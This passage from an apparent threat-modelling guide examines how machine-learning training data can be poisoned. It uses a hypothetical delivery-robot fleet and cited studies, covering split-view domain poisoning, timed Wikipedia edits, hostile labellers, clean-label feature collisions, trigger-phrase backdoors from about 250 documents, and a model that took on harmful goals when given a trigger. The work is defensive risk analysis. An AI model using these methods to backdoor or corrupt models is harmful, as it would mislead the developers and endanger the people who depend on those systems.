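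The fault model also has a feedback loop, which runs through the workshop's repair records. A false temperature reading sets off an alarm, and a mechanic replaces a working motor and logs the replacement. The training software then treats the false reading as an early sign of a real fault. A mechanic who tests the motor first and logs "no fault found" breaks the loop.

An attacker may also be able to influence when retraining happens. Zhang and colleagues' framework retrains the model when it detects drift in the data. They warn that adversaries can exploit drift by shifting the data slowly and deliberately, so they want new data checked for poisoning before the model learns from them.

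Husky AI does not learn from what users send, so Embrace The Red lists the threat that someone might upload many wrongly labelled images but marks it as not applicable. Such an entry is worth keeping on file because the threat would apply if somebody decided to train on user uploads.

### Where three published maps begin

The three published cases trace their data back to different points. The thesis uses a patient-monitoring diagram like the one in Jaal and Bahsi's study and explains its boundaries. Sensors for blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen share a trusted zone with the controller that collects their readings. Jaal accepts that the links between them carry some risk, but argues that a small network worn on the body can be secure. The zone ends where the controller sends its data to a smartphone app.

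This boundary covers communication between devices, but the diagram has no boundary between the body and the sensor. If somebody straps the heart-rate sensor to the wrong person, it will accurately measure that person's heart rate, and the readings will pass through the diagram as trusted data. Jaal notes that sensor readings may also serve as raw data for training, so the error could spread beyond one patient's record.

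The diagram's starting point also affects one of the thesis's main claims, that attacks specific to machine learning need a conventional attack to succeed first. This is plausible for the routes on Jaal's map, which all begin at a program, a store or a connection, but not for a patterned board in the street. One of the four expert reviewers suggested mentioning rogue employees and physical attacks, but Jaal left them out of the list as conventional threats. That may be reasonable in a thesis about threats specific to machine learning, but if the delivery company did the same, its list would omit the hostile labeller and most of the threats in the street.

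The map by Zhang and colleagues has two external entities, one supplying raw images and the other supplying pretrained models. Listing the model supplier separately is a strength because it leads the team to consider whether a supplier might deliver a model with a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also assess external entities against all six STRIDE categories, rather than only the usual spoofing and repudiation, and so identify tampering at the image source, which they rate as highly likely.

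The analysis has a weak point in its "raw images" entity, which covers both poisoned training data and adversarial inputs even though different people can tamper with each. The training images in the experiments came from CityPersons, a public set of 2,975 street photographs from German cities that other researchers had built from an earlier dataset. The compilers and hosts of that set could alter it, while anyone near the road could alter what a car's camera sees. Splitting "raw images" into two entities would have separated these groups.

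The Husky AI threat model traces its training images back only as far as the Bing search engine. Embrace The Red considers an attacker who changes images on their way from Bing, and counts this threat as mitigated because the program verifies the identity of Bing's server. The published list of threats also covers an intruder who alters the stored images, but has no entry for someone who puts a misleading photograph online for Bing to find. The author cleaned the images by hand, which is probably enough for about 4,300 pictures in a demonstration project. The threat model also relies on downloading the images again if someone deletes them, but a new search may return different pictures, so Bing is not a reference copy.

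### How much detail a map needs

A more detailed map produces more threats to consider. Microsoft's threat modelling tool proposed 96 threats for Husky AI, a small system, and Embrace The Red reports that engineers commonly complain about the noise and the time it takes to review. Zhang and colleagues also had 96 combinations to rate, from 16 elements and six STRIDE categories. Jaal's diagram has 39 elements, which give 147 combinations under the usual STRIDE rules before any are excluded based on trust boundaries. The thesis identifies eleven distinct threats in the end.

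A map can also be too coarse, as the single box for raw images shows. A workable rule is to split an item only when its parts would get different answers in the table, especially about who can change them. The 200 robots can share a row as long as the same people have access to all of them. If an outside garage services 20 of them, those 20 need their own row. In Husky AI, pictures and labels could share a row, because anyone with access to the folders can change both.

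The same rule applies to a proposal from one of Jaal's reviewers to separate the store of the deployed model from the store of older models and their metadata. The split is worth making if different accounts can write to the two stores. The rule also helps in placing trust boundaries. Jaal found the boundaries around sensors and apps fairly clear, but had trouble placing them between the machine learning components, and settled on one each for data processing, model development and operation. A team with the same difficulty can look for the points where the list of people who can change the data grows or shrinks.

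Some faults are visible on the map. A source without an owner is a warning sign, because nobody will notice when its contents change or know whether a change was legitimate. Not knowing who introduced a dataset, or when, is another. The NSA guidance treats missing metadata as a security risk in its own right, partly because it makes data hard to interpret. Other warning signs are a weekly retraining process with no arrow from live data and a "who can change them" column that lists only the people authorised to make changes.

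Zhang and colleagues want every dataset, transformation, training run and model to be traceable to its source. The delivery company can try this on a small scale by picking ten of last week's 50,000 images at random. For each image, the team should be able to say which robot took it and when, who labelled it, and which programs changed it. If the trail for three of them ends at a shared folder with no record of where the files came from, the map is missing a source.

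## Describing the attacker and listing the threats

The fleet's data map shows who could change each item, but not what they might want or how capable they are. A passer-by and a hostile labeller pose very different dangers, so the team writes a short profile of each attacker, then methodically works out what that attacker could do.

### What goes into a profile

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities, meaning what the attacker can alter. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that threat models should also include cost, because a real attacker takes the cheapest route to the objective. For a system that retrains every week, it helps to split cost into budget and patience, so that a profile covers the attacker's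 goal, knowledge, capabilities, budget and patience.

The stated aim should be specific enough for a test to show whether the attacker achieved it. One attacker may want general degradation, meaning more errors of every kind. Another may want only one specific error, such as a wrong answer for the kerb outside a particular café. A third may want a backdoor. A weekly accuracy test on ordinary images has a fair chance of revealing general degradation, but it would probably miss the other two.

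In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris use three common labels for an attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its defences, and has a copy of the training data. A grey-box attacker knows some of the details, and a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the answers. A plain list of what the attacker knows is more useful, because these labels fit the fleet poorly. For example, someone who labels its images all day may know them better than the company's engineers do, yet has never seen the model.

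Access covers which records the attacker can change, how many, and whether they can alter the image, the label or both. It also covers what feedback the attacker can get. People outside the company can't query the vision model over the internet, but they can put a box on the pavement and watch what the robot does.

An attacker's budget includes skill and working time, which researchers often leave out. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack used fewer queries but may well have taken more working hours.

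### Three profiles for the fleet

Suppose the contractor employs 25 labellers who share the week's 50,000 images equally. Each then labels 2,000 images, or 4% of the total. The other figures in the table are also hypothetical.

| | Passer-by | Labeller at the contractor | Well-funded competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make a robot stop or misread an object, mostly for amusement | One chosen error: the model takes a certain type of kerb for flat pavement | A backdoor that makes robots fail in public on cue |
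| Knowledge | Whatever the robot's reactions reveal | The images, the labelling instructions and the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss | The public image list, former employees' recollections and the behaviour of robots in the street |
| Access | The scene in front of the camera, but no labels | 2,000 labels a week, but no pixels | Lapsed web domains on the image list, the street and possibly a bribed labeller |
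| Budget | £20 and an afternoon | Working hours, with a job to lose | £500,000 and a small team, with a lawsuit to fear |
| Patience | A day | Several months | A year or more |

The middle profile describes one hostile person. If the contractor's managers were hostile, or an intruder controlled its computers, the attacker would have access to all 50,000 labels, and a second check by the same contractor would be worth very little. The company should write that case up separately.

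The competitor can also act through the other two, by paying a labeller or sending somebody out with a patterned board. It may have better options than tampering, such as hiring away the company's engineers or lobbying the city to restrict pavement robots. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that white-box attackers probably have easier ways to do harm. For example, somebody who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a cancer diagnosis could get the same result by editing the patient's record. Any attacker profile can usefully end with what the attacker would do if tampering proved too difficult.

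### One per cent or 250 records

Assuming that an attacker controls 1% of the data is different from assuming that they control 250 records, because the number of records in 1% grows with the dataset. Threat modellers often treat the two assumptions as equivalent.

| Training set | 1% of the records | 250 records as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One week of fleet images (50,000) | 500 | 0.5% |
| One year of fleet images (2.6 million) | 26,000 | About 0.01% |
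| A web image list of 100 million | 1 million | 0.00025% |

The company keeps 250 images per robot each week, so an attacker who steals one robot's signing key might control that many. Two stolen keys would give the attacker 1% of a week's images. If the company trained on a full year of images, the attacker would need the keys of 104 robots to control 1% of the year's images in a single week.

Whether to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples depends on where their access comes from. A labeller who handles 4% of everything keeps that share as the dataset grows. A passer-by's share shrinks, because the number of robots that pass a board doesn't grow with the number of stored images. Someone buying lapsed domains gets a fixed number of images for each domain, so a fixed number fits better there too.

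Whether the share or the number of false records matters more also depends on the attack. The share is likely to be important if the attacker wants to degrade the model's general performance, because the true records counteract the false ones. The number may matter more for a backdoor. In 2025, Anthropic and its research partners found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of several sizes.

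Much of the research assumes that attackers can alter a larger share of the training data than the fleet's attackers could easily reach. Grosse and colleagues drew on a review of 16 poisoning papers. The attacks in 13 of them altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. For the fleet, that means altering at least 5,000 images a week, which the whole contractor could do but one labeller could not.

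An attacker's changes can accumulate over time. A labeller who falsifies 25 labels a week produces 250 false labels in ten weeks. If the company keeps old images in the training set, the model learns from all 250. If it restarts each week from the pretrained weights and uses only the latest images, each model trains on at most 25 false labels. A complete description of access therefore includes how many records the attacker can change per week and how long the company keeps them in the training set.

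### From failures to threats with STRIDE-AI

A team that starts with attackers can find only the threats that its imagined attackers would think of. *STRIDE-AI*, by Mauri and Damiani, starts with the assets instead. It combines Microsoft's STRIDE categories with an idea from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering practice in which a team asks what each part is for, how it could fail and what would happen next. The steps for the week's labelled images are as follows.

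1. *Identify the asset and its purpose.* Mauri and Damiani distinguish seven kinds of data asset: requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data (examples added by transforming or generating data), held-out test cases and the model's own outputs. The week's 50,000 images are labelled data. Their purpose is to give the vision model correct examples of what the robots meet.
2. *List the ways it can fail.* Labelled data fail if enough items are missing, if somebody adds enough spurious items, or if somebody changes enough labels. The team can borrow another failure from the entry on raw data, which is that the images do not represent the places where the robots work.
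3. *Trace the effects.* The team works out what each failure would do to the model, and then to a robot on the pavement.
4. *Match each failure to a security property and a STRIDE threat.* Mauri and Damiani assign authenticity and integrity to labelled data, and so arrive at spoofing and tampering.
5. *Find the conditions.* The security analyst and the developers work out what would have to be true for each threat to happen.

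| Failure | Effect on the robots | Property and STRIDE threat | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images are missing | The model sees too few kerbs at night and misses them | Availability: denial of service | An intruder deletes evening images, or junk traffic blocks the evening uploads |
| Spurious images are present | The model learns from scenes that no robot saw | Authenticity: spoofing | Someone uploads images with a stolen robot key |
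| Labels are wrong | The robots drive off kerbs | Integrity: tampering | A labeller marks kerbs as pavement, or an intruder rewrites labels in the training store |
| Images are unrepresentative | The robots do badly in streets the model rarely saw | No close match; tampering is the nearest | Someone files false problem reports so that images of one street fill the labelling queue |

Mauri and Damiani's published mapping omits availability for labelled data, although in the same entry they describe attackers who add random samples until no model trained on the data is useful, and say that such attacks target availability. A team that copied only the two listed properties would miss the first row of the table. It is safer to consider all six STRIDE categories for each failure.

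The other weakness is that the definition of integrity does not cover a hostile labeller. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as a guarantee that unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information. A hostile labeller has permission to write labels, so writing false ones does not violate integrity under this definition. The list of failures still catches the problem, because the analyst considers whether the labels are wrong before considering who was allowed to write them. This is the best reason to use the method for data from outside suppliers.

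### Attack trees

Mauri and Damiani find the conditions for a threat by drawing an *attack tree*, which has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. At some branches the attacker needs only one of the items below, and at others all of them.

One example is a European renewable energy company that predicts equipment failures. Sensors at its power stations send readings to data logger cards, which sign them. The company then labels the readings and streams them to an outside platform as training data. An attacker could inject spurious readings into this stream or change the labels on genuine ones. The signatures let the analyst rule out injection, but they don't protect the labels, which the company adds after the cards have signed the readings.

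The fleet has the same gap, since each robot signs its images days before anyone labels them. A tree for the labeller's aim might look like this:

- Goal: the next model takes a certain type of kerb for flat pavement
  - Falsify the labels on genuine images (either is enough)
    - A labeller marks the kerbs wrongly and the second check misses most of them
    - An intruder rewrites the labels in the training store
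  - Add false images (the attacker needs all three)
    - Obtain a robot's signing key
    - Get the images into the week's 50,000
    - Get the wrong label attached to them
  - Change the street (the attacker needs both)
    - Disguise real kerbs so that they look like pavement
    - Rely on the labeller to accept the disguise

The tree shows which steps have to occur together, which the STRIDE-AI table does not. Every branch ends with a false label, so independently checking the labels against the images could block most of the routes. However, if the check happens before the labels reach the training store, the intruder can rewrite them afterwards. The disguised kerb is even harder to catch, because a second person looking at the same image may make the same mistake.

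Deleting branches saves time, but each deletion is valid only if the assumption behind it holds. The energy company can leave out the injection branch only as long as nobody can extract a signing key from a logger card. The team should record that assumption beside the deleted branch.

Trees take effort to draw and become unwieldy for broad goals. The company might draw one for each of its three or four worst outcomes and leave the rest as rows in a table.

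### Published lists of risks and attacks

A team can compare its own results with published lists. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, published one in 2020. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* describes it as 78 specific risks across nine components of a generic machine learning system, with a top ten drawn from the 78 and a separate list of ten system-wide risks. The blog's reviewer found it more like a library than a prompt, and noted that some entries are things an attacker might do while others are consequences, such as legal trouble. Tampering with input data appears under "trustworthiness".

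For the fleet's labelled images, the Berryville list would mainly add mundane but real problems. Its entry on text encoding might lead the team to check the import program that converts the contractor's label format. A fault there could swap two categories across all 50,000 images, and neither the STRIDE-AI table nor the attack tree covers it.

ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against machine learning systems. According to *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), ATLAS includes the preparations for an attack, such as searching a victim's technical blogs and research papers or acquiring ready-made attack software. An analysis that starts with the company's own assets can easily miss these preparations. For example, if one of the fleet's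 engineers names the public image list in a blog post, the competitor can work out which lapsed domains are worth buying.

ATLAS is incomplete. Foundjem and colleagues assembled 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers, and they report several that ATLAS did not cover. A language model extracted the details from more than 300 articles, so a team should check any entry against its original source before relying on it.

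NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2), the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues from the opening section, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The team can use it with each attacker profile to check whether researchers have found an attack that needs only the powers in that profile. The labeller controls labels but not pixels, which is enough to flip labels. The buyer of a lapsed domain controls pixels but perhaps not the description on the list, so the team would look under clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct. The taxonomy supplies standard names for these attacks, but it doesn't cover facts specific to the company, such as its contractor having also labelled the evaluation set.

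### How realistic are these attackers?

Many studies of adversarial inputs assume an attacker who computes gradients. For an image, a gradient shows which way to change each pixel so that the model's error rises fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples, gradient-based or otherwise. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques known for decades.

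This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample came from pages the detector was unsure about, so it would not include a page that an attacker had optimised well enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues were more careful in their conference slides than in their title. They said in the slides that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

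*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. The paper shows that this view is still current but adds little new evidence for it.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues anonymously surveyed 271 people who work with AI, recruited through personal contacts, social media and professional Slack groups. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Only 4.7% reported outside access to both the training data and the live inputs, which a backdoor attack usually needs.

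The training data were less isolated than these answers suggest. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and a backdoor can enter through those models too.

The survey measured only the access that participants knew about, and it did not measure attacks. Most participants worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. The questionnaire separated employees and clients from "third parties", and it is unclear which group a labelling contractor would belong to. The fleet's engineers could truthfully answer that outsiders cannot query their vision model, even though the robots photograph whatever strangers put in front of them.

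Raff and colleagues are the most sceptical. In a 2025 position paper, they rate poisoning as "unrealistic" for black-box and grey-box attackers and "impractical" for white-box ones, but evasion (the use of adversarial inputs) as "realistic" unless it requires full knowledge of the model. They based these ratings on a simple cost model, whose values they inferred partly from their own judgement. They also searched the ATLAS case studies and well-known papers for real attacks, and found no black-box or grey-box poisoning attacks.

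Their selection rules explain part of that result. They excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users taught to produce racist tweets through their conversations with it. The same rule would exclude a bribed labeller who marks kerbs wrongly by hand. Raff and colleagues accept that an attacker could get hired as a labeller, but they expect such an attack to be harder when several people label the same image.

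Published incidents are also an incomplete record, since companies cannot report poisoning they do not notice. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, tried to estimate how many incidents never reach the media, and Grosse and colleagues cite previous reports of both poisoning and evasion in practice. In their own survey, they asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers were spread too evenly around 50 to be usable.

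The evidence supports looking first at crude attacks on the fleet. The labeller can mark a kerb as pavement without using the model's gradients, and the passer-by needs only a board to carry out an attack.

### Rare attacks that could do severe harm

A rare attack may still deserve attention if its consequences are bad enough. The cost model from Raff and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has accuracy A, attackers target a fraction p of its predictions, and every attack succeeds. A robust model, one trained to resist adversarial inputs, is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let r be the cost of an error caused by an attacker divided by the cost of an ordinary error. If training costs are ignored, rearranging their equation gives the largest loss of accuracy, z, that the company should accept in exchange for robustness:

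z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p)

In one example, the two kinds of error are equally harmful (r = 1), the non-robust model is 95% accurate and attackers target 1% of predictions. The robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. If attackers target just one prediction in 10,000, the acceptable loss of accuracy falls to about 0.01 percentage points, so robustness is hardly worth considering.

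But the two errors may not be equally harmful. An ordinary mistake might delay a parcel by a minute, while an attacker could time an error so that a robot rolls off the kerb in front of a cyclist. If the second error is 1,000 times as harmful, the acceptable loss rises to about 8.6 percentage points, even though the attack is just as rare. Raff and colleagues say that a robust model can be worthwhile when adversarial errors are much more harmful, and that their ratings describe the average company, not every actor or use.

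The argument is weak because both r and p are guesses. With a large enough figure for harm, a team could justify spending on almost anything. The argument better supports investigating a threat and looking for a cheap precaution than buying the most expensive defence. Keeping the kerb attack on the list takes one line in a table, whereas Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 times as much computation as training an ordinary one.

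## Tampering with training data

Poisoned records can change a model only if someone gets them into its training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that a vast literature on poisoning assumes the attacker can modify the data, and they investigate whether one really could.

The delivery fleet is open to five main routes.

| Route | Trust assumption that fails | Access the attacker needs | Trace left |
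|---|---|---|---|
| A listed web address starts to serve a different picture | The address still serves what the list's compilers saw | Control of the web domain before the company downloads | A changed file and a new domain owner, visible only if someone kept the original or its hash |
| An edit arrives just before a scheduled copy | Reviewers remove bad edits before anyone copies the page | A user account and knowledge of the schedule | The edit and its reversal in the page's history; the bad version stays in the copy |
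| Someone enters false labels | The label describes the picture | A labelling account or write access to the labels | The account and time of each label; disagreement with a second labeller |
| A contractor or user submits false material | People who send records report what they saw | A contract, an app account or an open comment form | A submission record, possibly under a shared or invented identity |
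| An insider changes the data or how programs select them | Staff use their permissions only for their jobs | Write access to the training store or its programs | Access logs and code history, unless the insider can edit those too |

### Pictures that change after somebody lists them

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million addresses with captions, and users have to download the pictures from the original sites. The people who compile these datasets publish lists because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The content at an address can change after the list is published. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and serve a new picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the dataset's creators and later users see different things at the same address.

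"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates what it would have cost in 2022 and 2023 to tamper with image datasets by buying expired domains that they link to. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05%. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. For example, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of face photographs from 2014. New datasets can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, domains costing less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images.

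The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not the caption, which is fixed in the list. Controlling the pictures was enough for the attack to work on the one model that Carlini and colleagues trained to test it. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total. For 60% of the pictures they targeted, the model gave the wrong label that they had chosen. When they tried to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe for work, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

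The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domain. To see whether anyone still downloaded them, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error to every request for an image, and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The delivery company pretrained its model once, on pictures it already holds, so the competitor described earlier would gain nothing by buying a domain now unless the company downloads the list again.

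Somebody could have been doing this for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of it. They searched for domains that had new owners and now served different images. In CC3M, a list of 3.3 million images, they found one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but about 183 million of its images, across 4.2 million domains, had changed in some way by August 2022. The team inspected a few thousand of those domains by hand, and could easily have missed a small attack among so many harmless changes.

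The prices are now out of date. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets published hashes of the image contents. The researchers also added a hash-checking option, which users have to turn on, to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. The fleet's list also lacks them.

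### Edits timed to beat a deadline

Model developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Anything on a page when the copying program reaches it stays in that copy permanently, so a malicious edit can end up in training data even though Wikipedia's volunteers reverse a lot of vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues use the term *frontrunning* for timing an edit so that it is copied before it is reversed.

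Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a page from how long it took to get there last time. Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From these timings, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

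These figures are calculated, since the researchers made no edits. They acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. On the other hand, they assumed only one attempt per article. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern language model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Poisoning 6.5% of those documents would affect about 0.004% of the full set.

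Carlini and colleagues proposed copying pages in random order, or holding each copy back until reviewers have had time to correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described frontrunning as a viable threat.

Any process with a known deadline has a similar problem. Suppose the fleet's second check of labels is on Thursday and the import program runs on Friday night. A labeller who changes a label on Friday afternoon avoids the check without having to disguise the change.

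### Labels, submissions and insiders

Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate a surprising amount of random label error, yet a tiny amount of deliberate error can make a network produce a mistake the attacker has chosen. Random errors mostly cancel out because they push the model in different directions, while a hostile labeller's errors all push it the same way.

False labels still have to outweigh the correct labels for the same kind of object. If 400 of the week's 50,000 images show one unusual type of kerb, falsifying 300 of those labels would affect only 0.6% of the training set but 75% of the labels for that kerb. A labeller who receives a random 4% of the images would see about 16 of the 400, and the correct labels on the other 384 would contradict any false ones. If labellers can pick their own images from the queue, one person could take nearly all 400. The company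 should therefore record how it assigns images, which is easy to overlook when listing who can change the labels.

A contractor that labels data sends whole records back to the company, so it could also replace pictures or add others. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions this route for language models, whose developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate those firms, but the paper says the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning through the public web.

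An attacker needs even less access to tamper with data through user submissions. Graf and colleagues studied comments on web pages, which a crawler may collect along with the article above them. They simulated the attack on 181,857 saved pages, 3.4% of which had a comment system. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and the filters then passed 5.5% of the affected pages. Multiplying these three percentages gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

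That total includes all the pages where commenting is impossible. If the attacker skipped them, the same figures give about 6,300 comments, assuming the crawler visits every page and no moderator deletes anything. Advertisements didn't work for this purpose because the crawler doesn't extract their text.

Insiders face the fewest obstacles, and the NSA guidance tells organisations to protect data against them from the moment of ingestion. The hardest insider attack to defend against may be one that leaves the records unaltered. For example, an engineer could edit the program that selects the week's 50,000 images so that it discards most pictures of wet kerbs. Every remaining picture would be genuine, with a correct label and a matching hash, and the only evidence of tampering would be a line in the code history.

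### How a few records change a model

If a share ε of the records is poisoned, the average loss that training tries to minimise becomes

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

where the two terms on the right are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned records. The training algorithm can't tell them apart, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

The effect depends on whether the two groups of records conflict. If an attacker labels some ordinary kerbs as pavement, the model can't fit both those records and the thousands of correctly labelled records of similar kerbs. Lowering one term raises the other, and when ε is small the model usually fits the clean records.

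A backdoor avoids the conflict. Suppose 250 images show a kerb with a small orange sticker, all labelled "pavement", and no other image contains one. The model can reduce its loss on those 250 by treating the sticker as a sign of pavement, without increasing its loss on the other 49,750. Adding another million images without stickers would greatly lower ε, but none of them would contradict the rule.

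For the same reason, a backdoored model can pass an ordinary accuracy test. The fleet's evaluation images contain no orange stickers, so the poisoned model and a clean one would give nearly the same answers. To find the backdoor, engineers would have to test with the sticker, and they don't know it exists.

Souly and colleagues checked this on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model that they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. On eight standard tests, none of its scores differed from the original model's by more than one percentage point. Engineers are also unlikely to find the trigger by accident. In most of their experiments, similar phrases seldom activated the backdoor.

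Ordinary tests can also miss poisoning that has no trigger. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes an experiment that replaced 0.001% of a dataset's training tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat harmful errors, but their scores on standard medical tests stayed about the same.

### Poison with correct labels

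Checking every label would not remove all poison, because a model can learn a false association from correctly labelled pictures. In the simplest case, the attacker puts the orange sticker only on real pavement. The contractor correctly labels each picture "pavement", and the model may come to rely on the sticker. This is more likely when the pictures are otherwise hard to classify, because using the sticker then reduces the loss more. The attacker later puts a sticker on a kerb to try to make the model classify it as pavement.

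A subtler method exploits the features of an image, the long series of numbers that a neural network computes from it before picking a label. Images with similar features tend to get the same label. An attacker can alter a photograph of pavement so that its features resemble those of one particular kerb, with changes too slight for a labeller to notice. Training on the altered photograph, with its correct label, makes the model more likely to call that kerb pavement. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, classes these "feature collision" attacks as clean-label attacks on models in fine-tuning. The fleet's weekly retraining is a form of fine-tuning, though an attacker would need a good idea of the features its model uses.

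Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces a summary of experiments in which researchers trained a language model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the bad Terminator's goals. The training examples described only good goals, and the model drew the bad ones from what it had learned earlier. The researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this, which seems right, because a reviewer would find nothing objectionable in the individual records.

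### The 250-document experiments

Until 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models seemed hard to poison, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than an attacker could practically plant. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and datasets.

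The researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

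Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

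The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or about 0.00016%

Poisoned data made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The share was less than a twentieth of that for the largest model, but the attack worked about equally well.

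Smaller experiments gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, the German backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, across shares from 0.1% to 5%. The attack required somewhat more examples when they were packed closely together, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

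The number of examples an attack needs can still vary with the training settings. In one set of GPT-3.5 experiments, changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, moved the number from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the number changes little with the size of the dataset when the attack and training method stay the same.

The 72 main runs tested only the gibberish backdoor, which is easy to measure and probably easy to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions in a particular context, would need more examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. ExecutiveGov, a news site about American government, reported that 250 documents could create a backdoor in a language model "of any size", which the experiments can't support.

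Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, at rates that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Fine-tuning that directly taught the opposite behaviour, answering German questions in English, reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. This test favours the defender because it assumes the developer knows which behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training, and they don't claim to have shown an attack that would last through a realistic development process.

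The result is at best suggestive for the fleet, because it comes from language models and doesn't prove that 250 photographs would compromise a vision model. Carlini and colleagues' test with 1,000 replaced pictures is closer evidence, but it involved a single model and had a different aim.

### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

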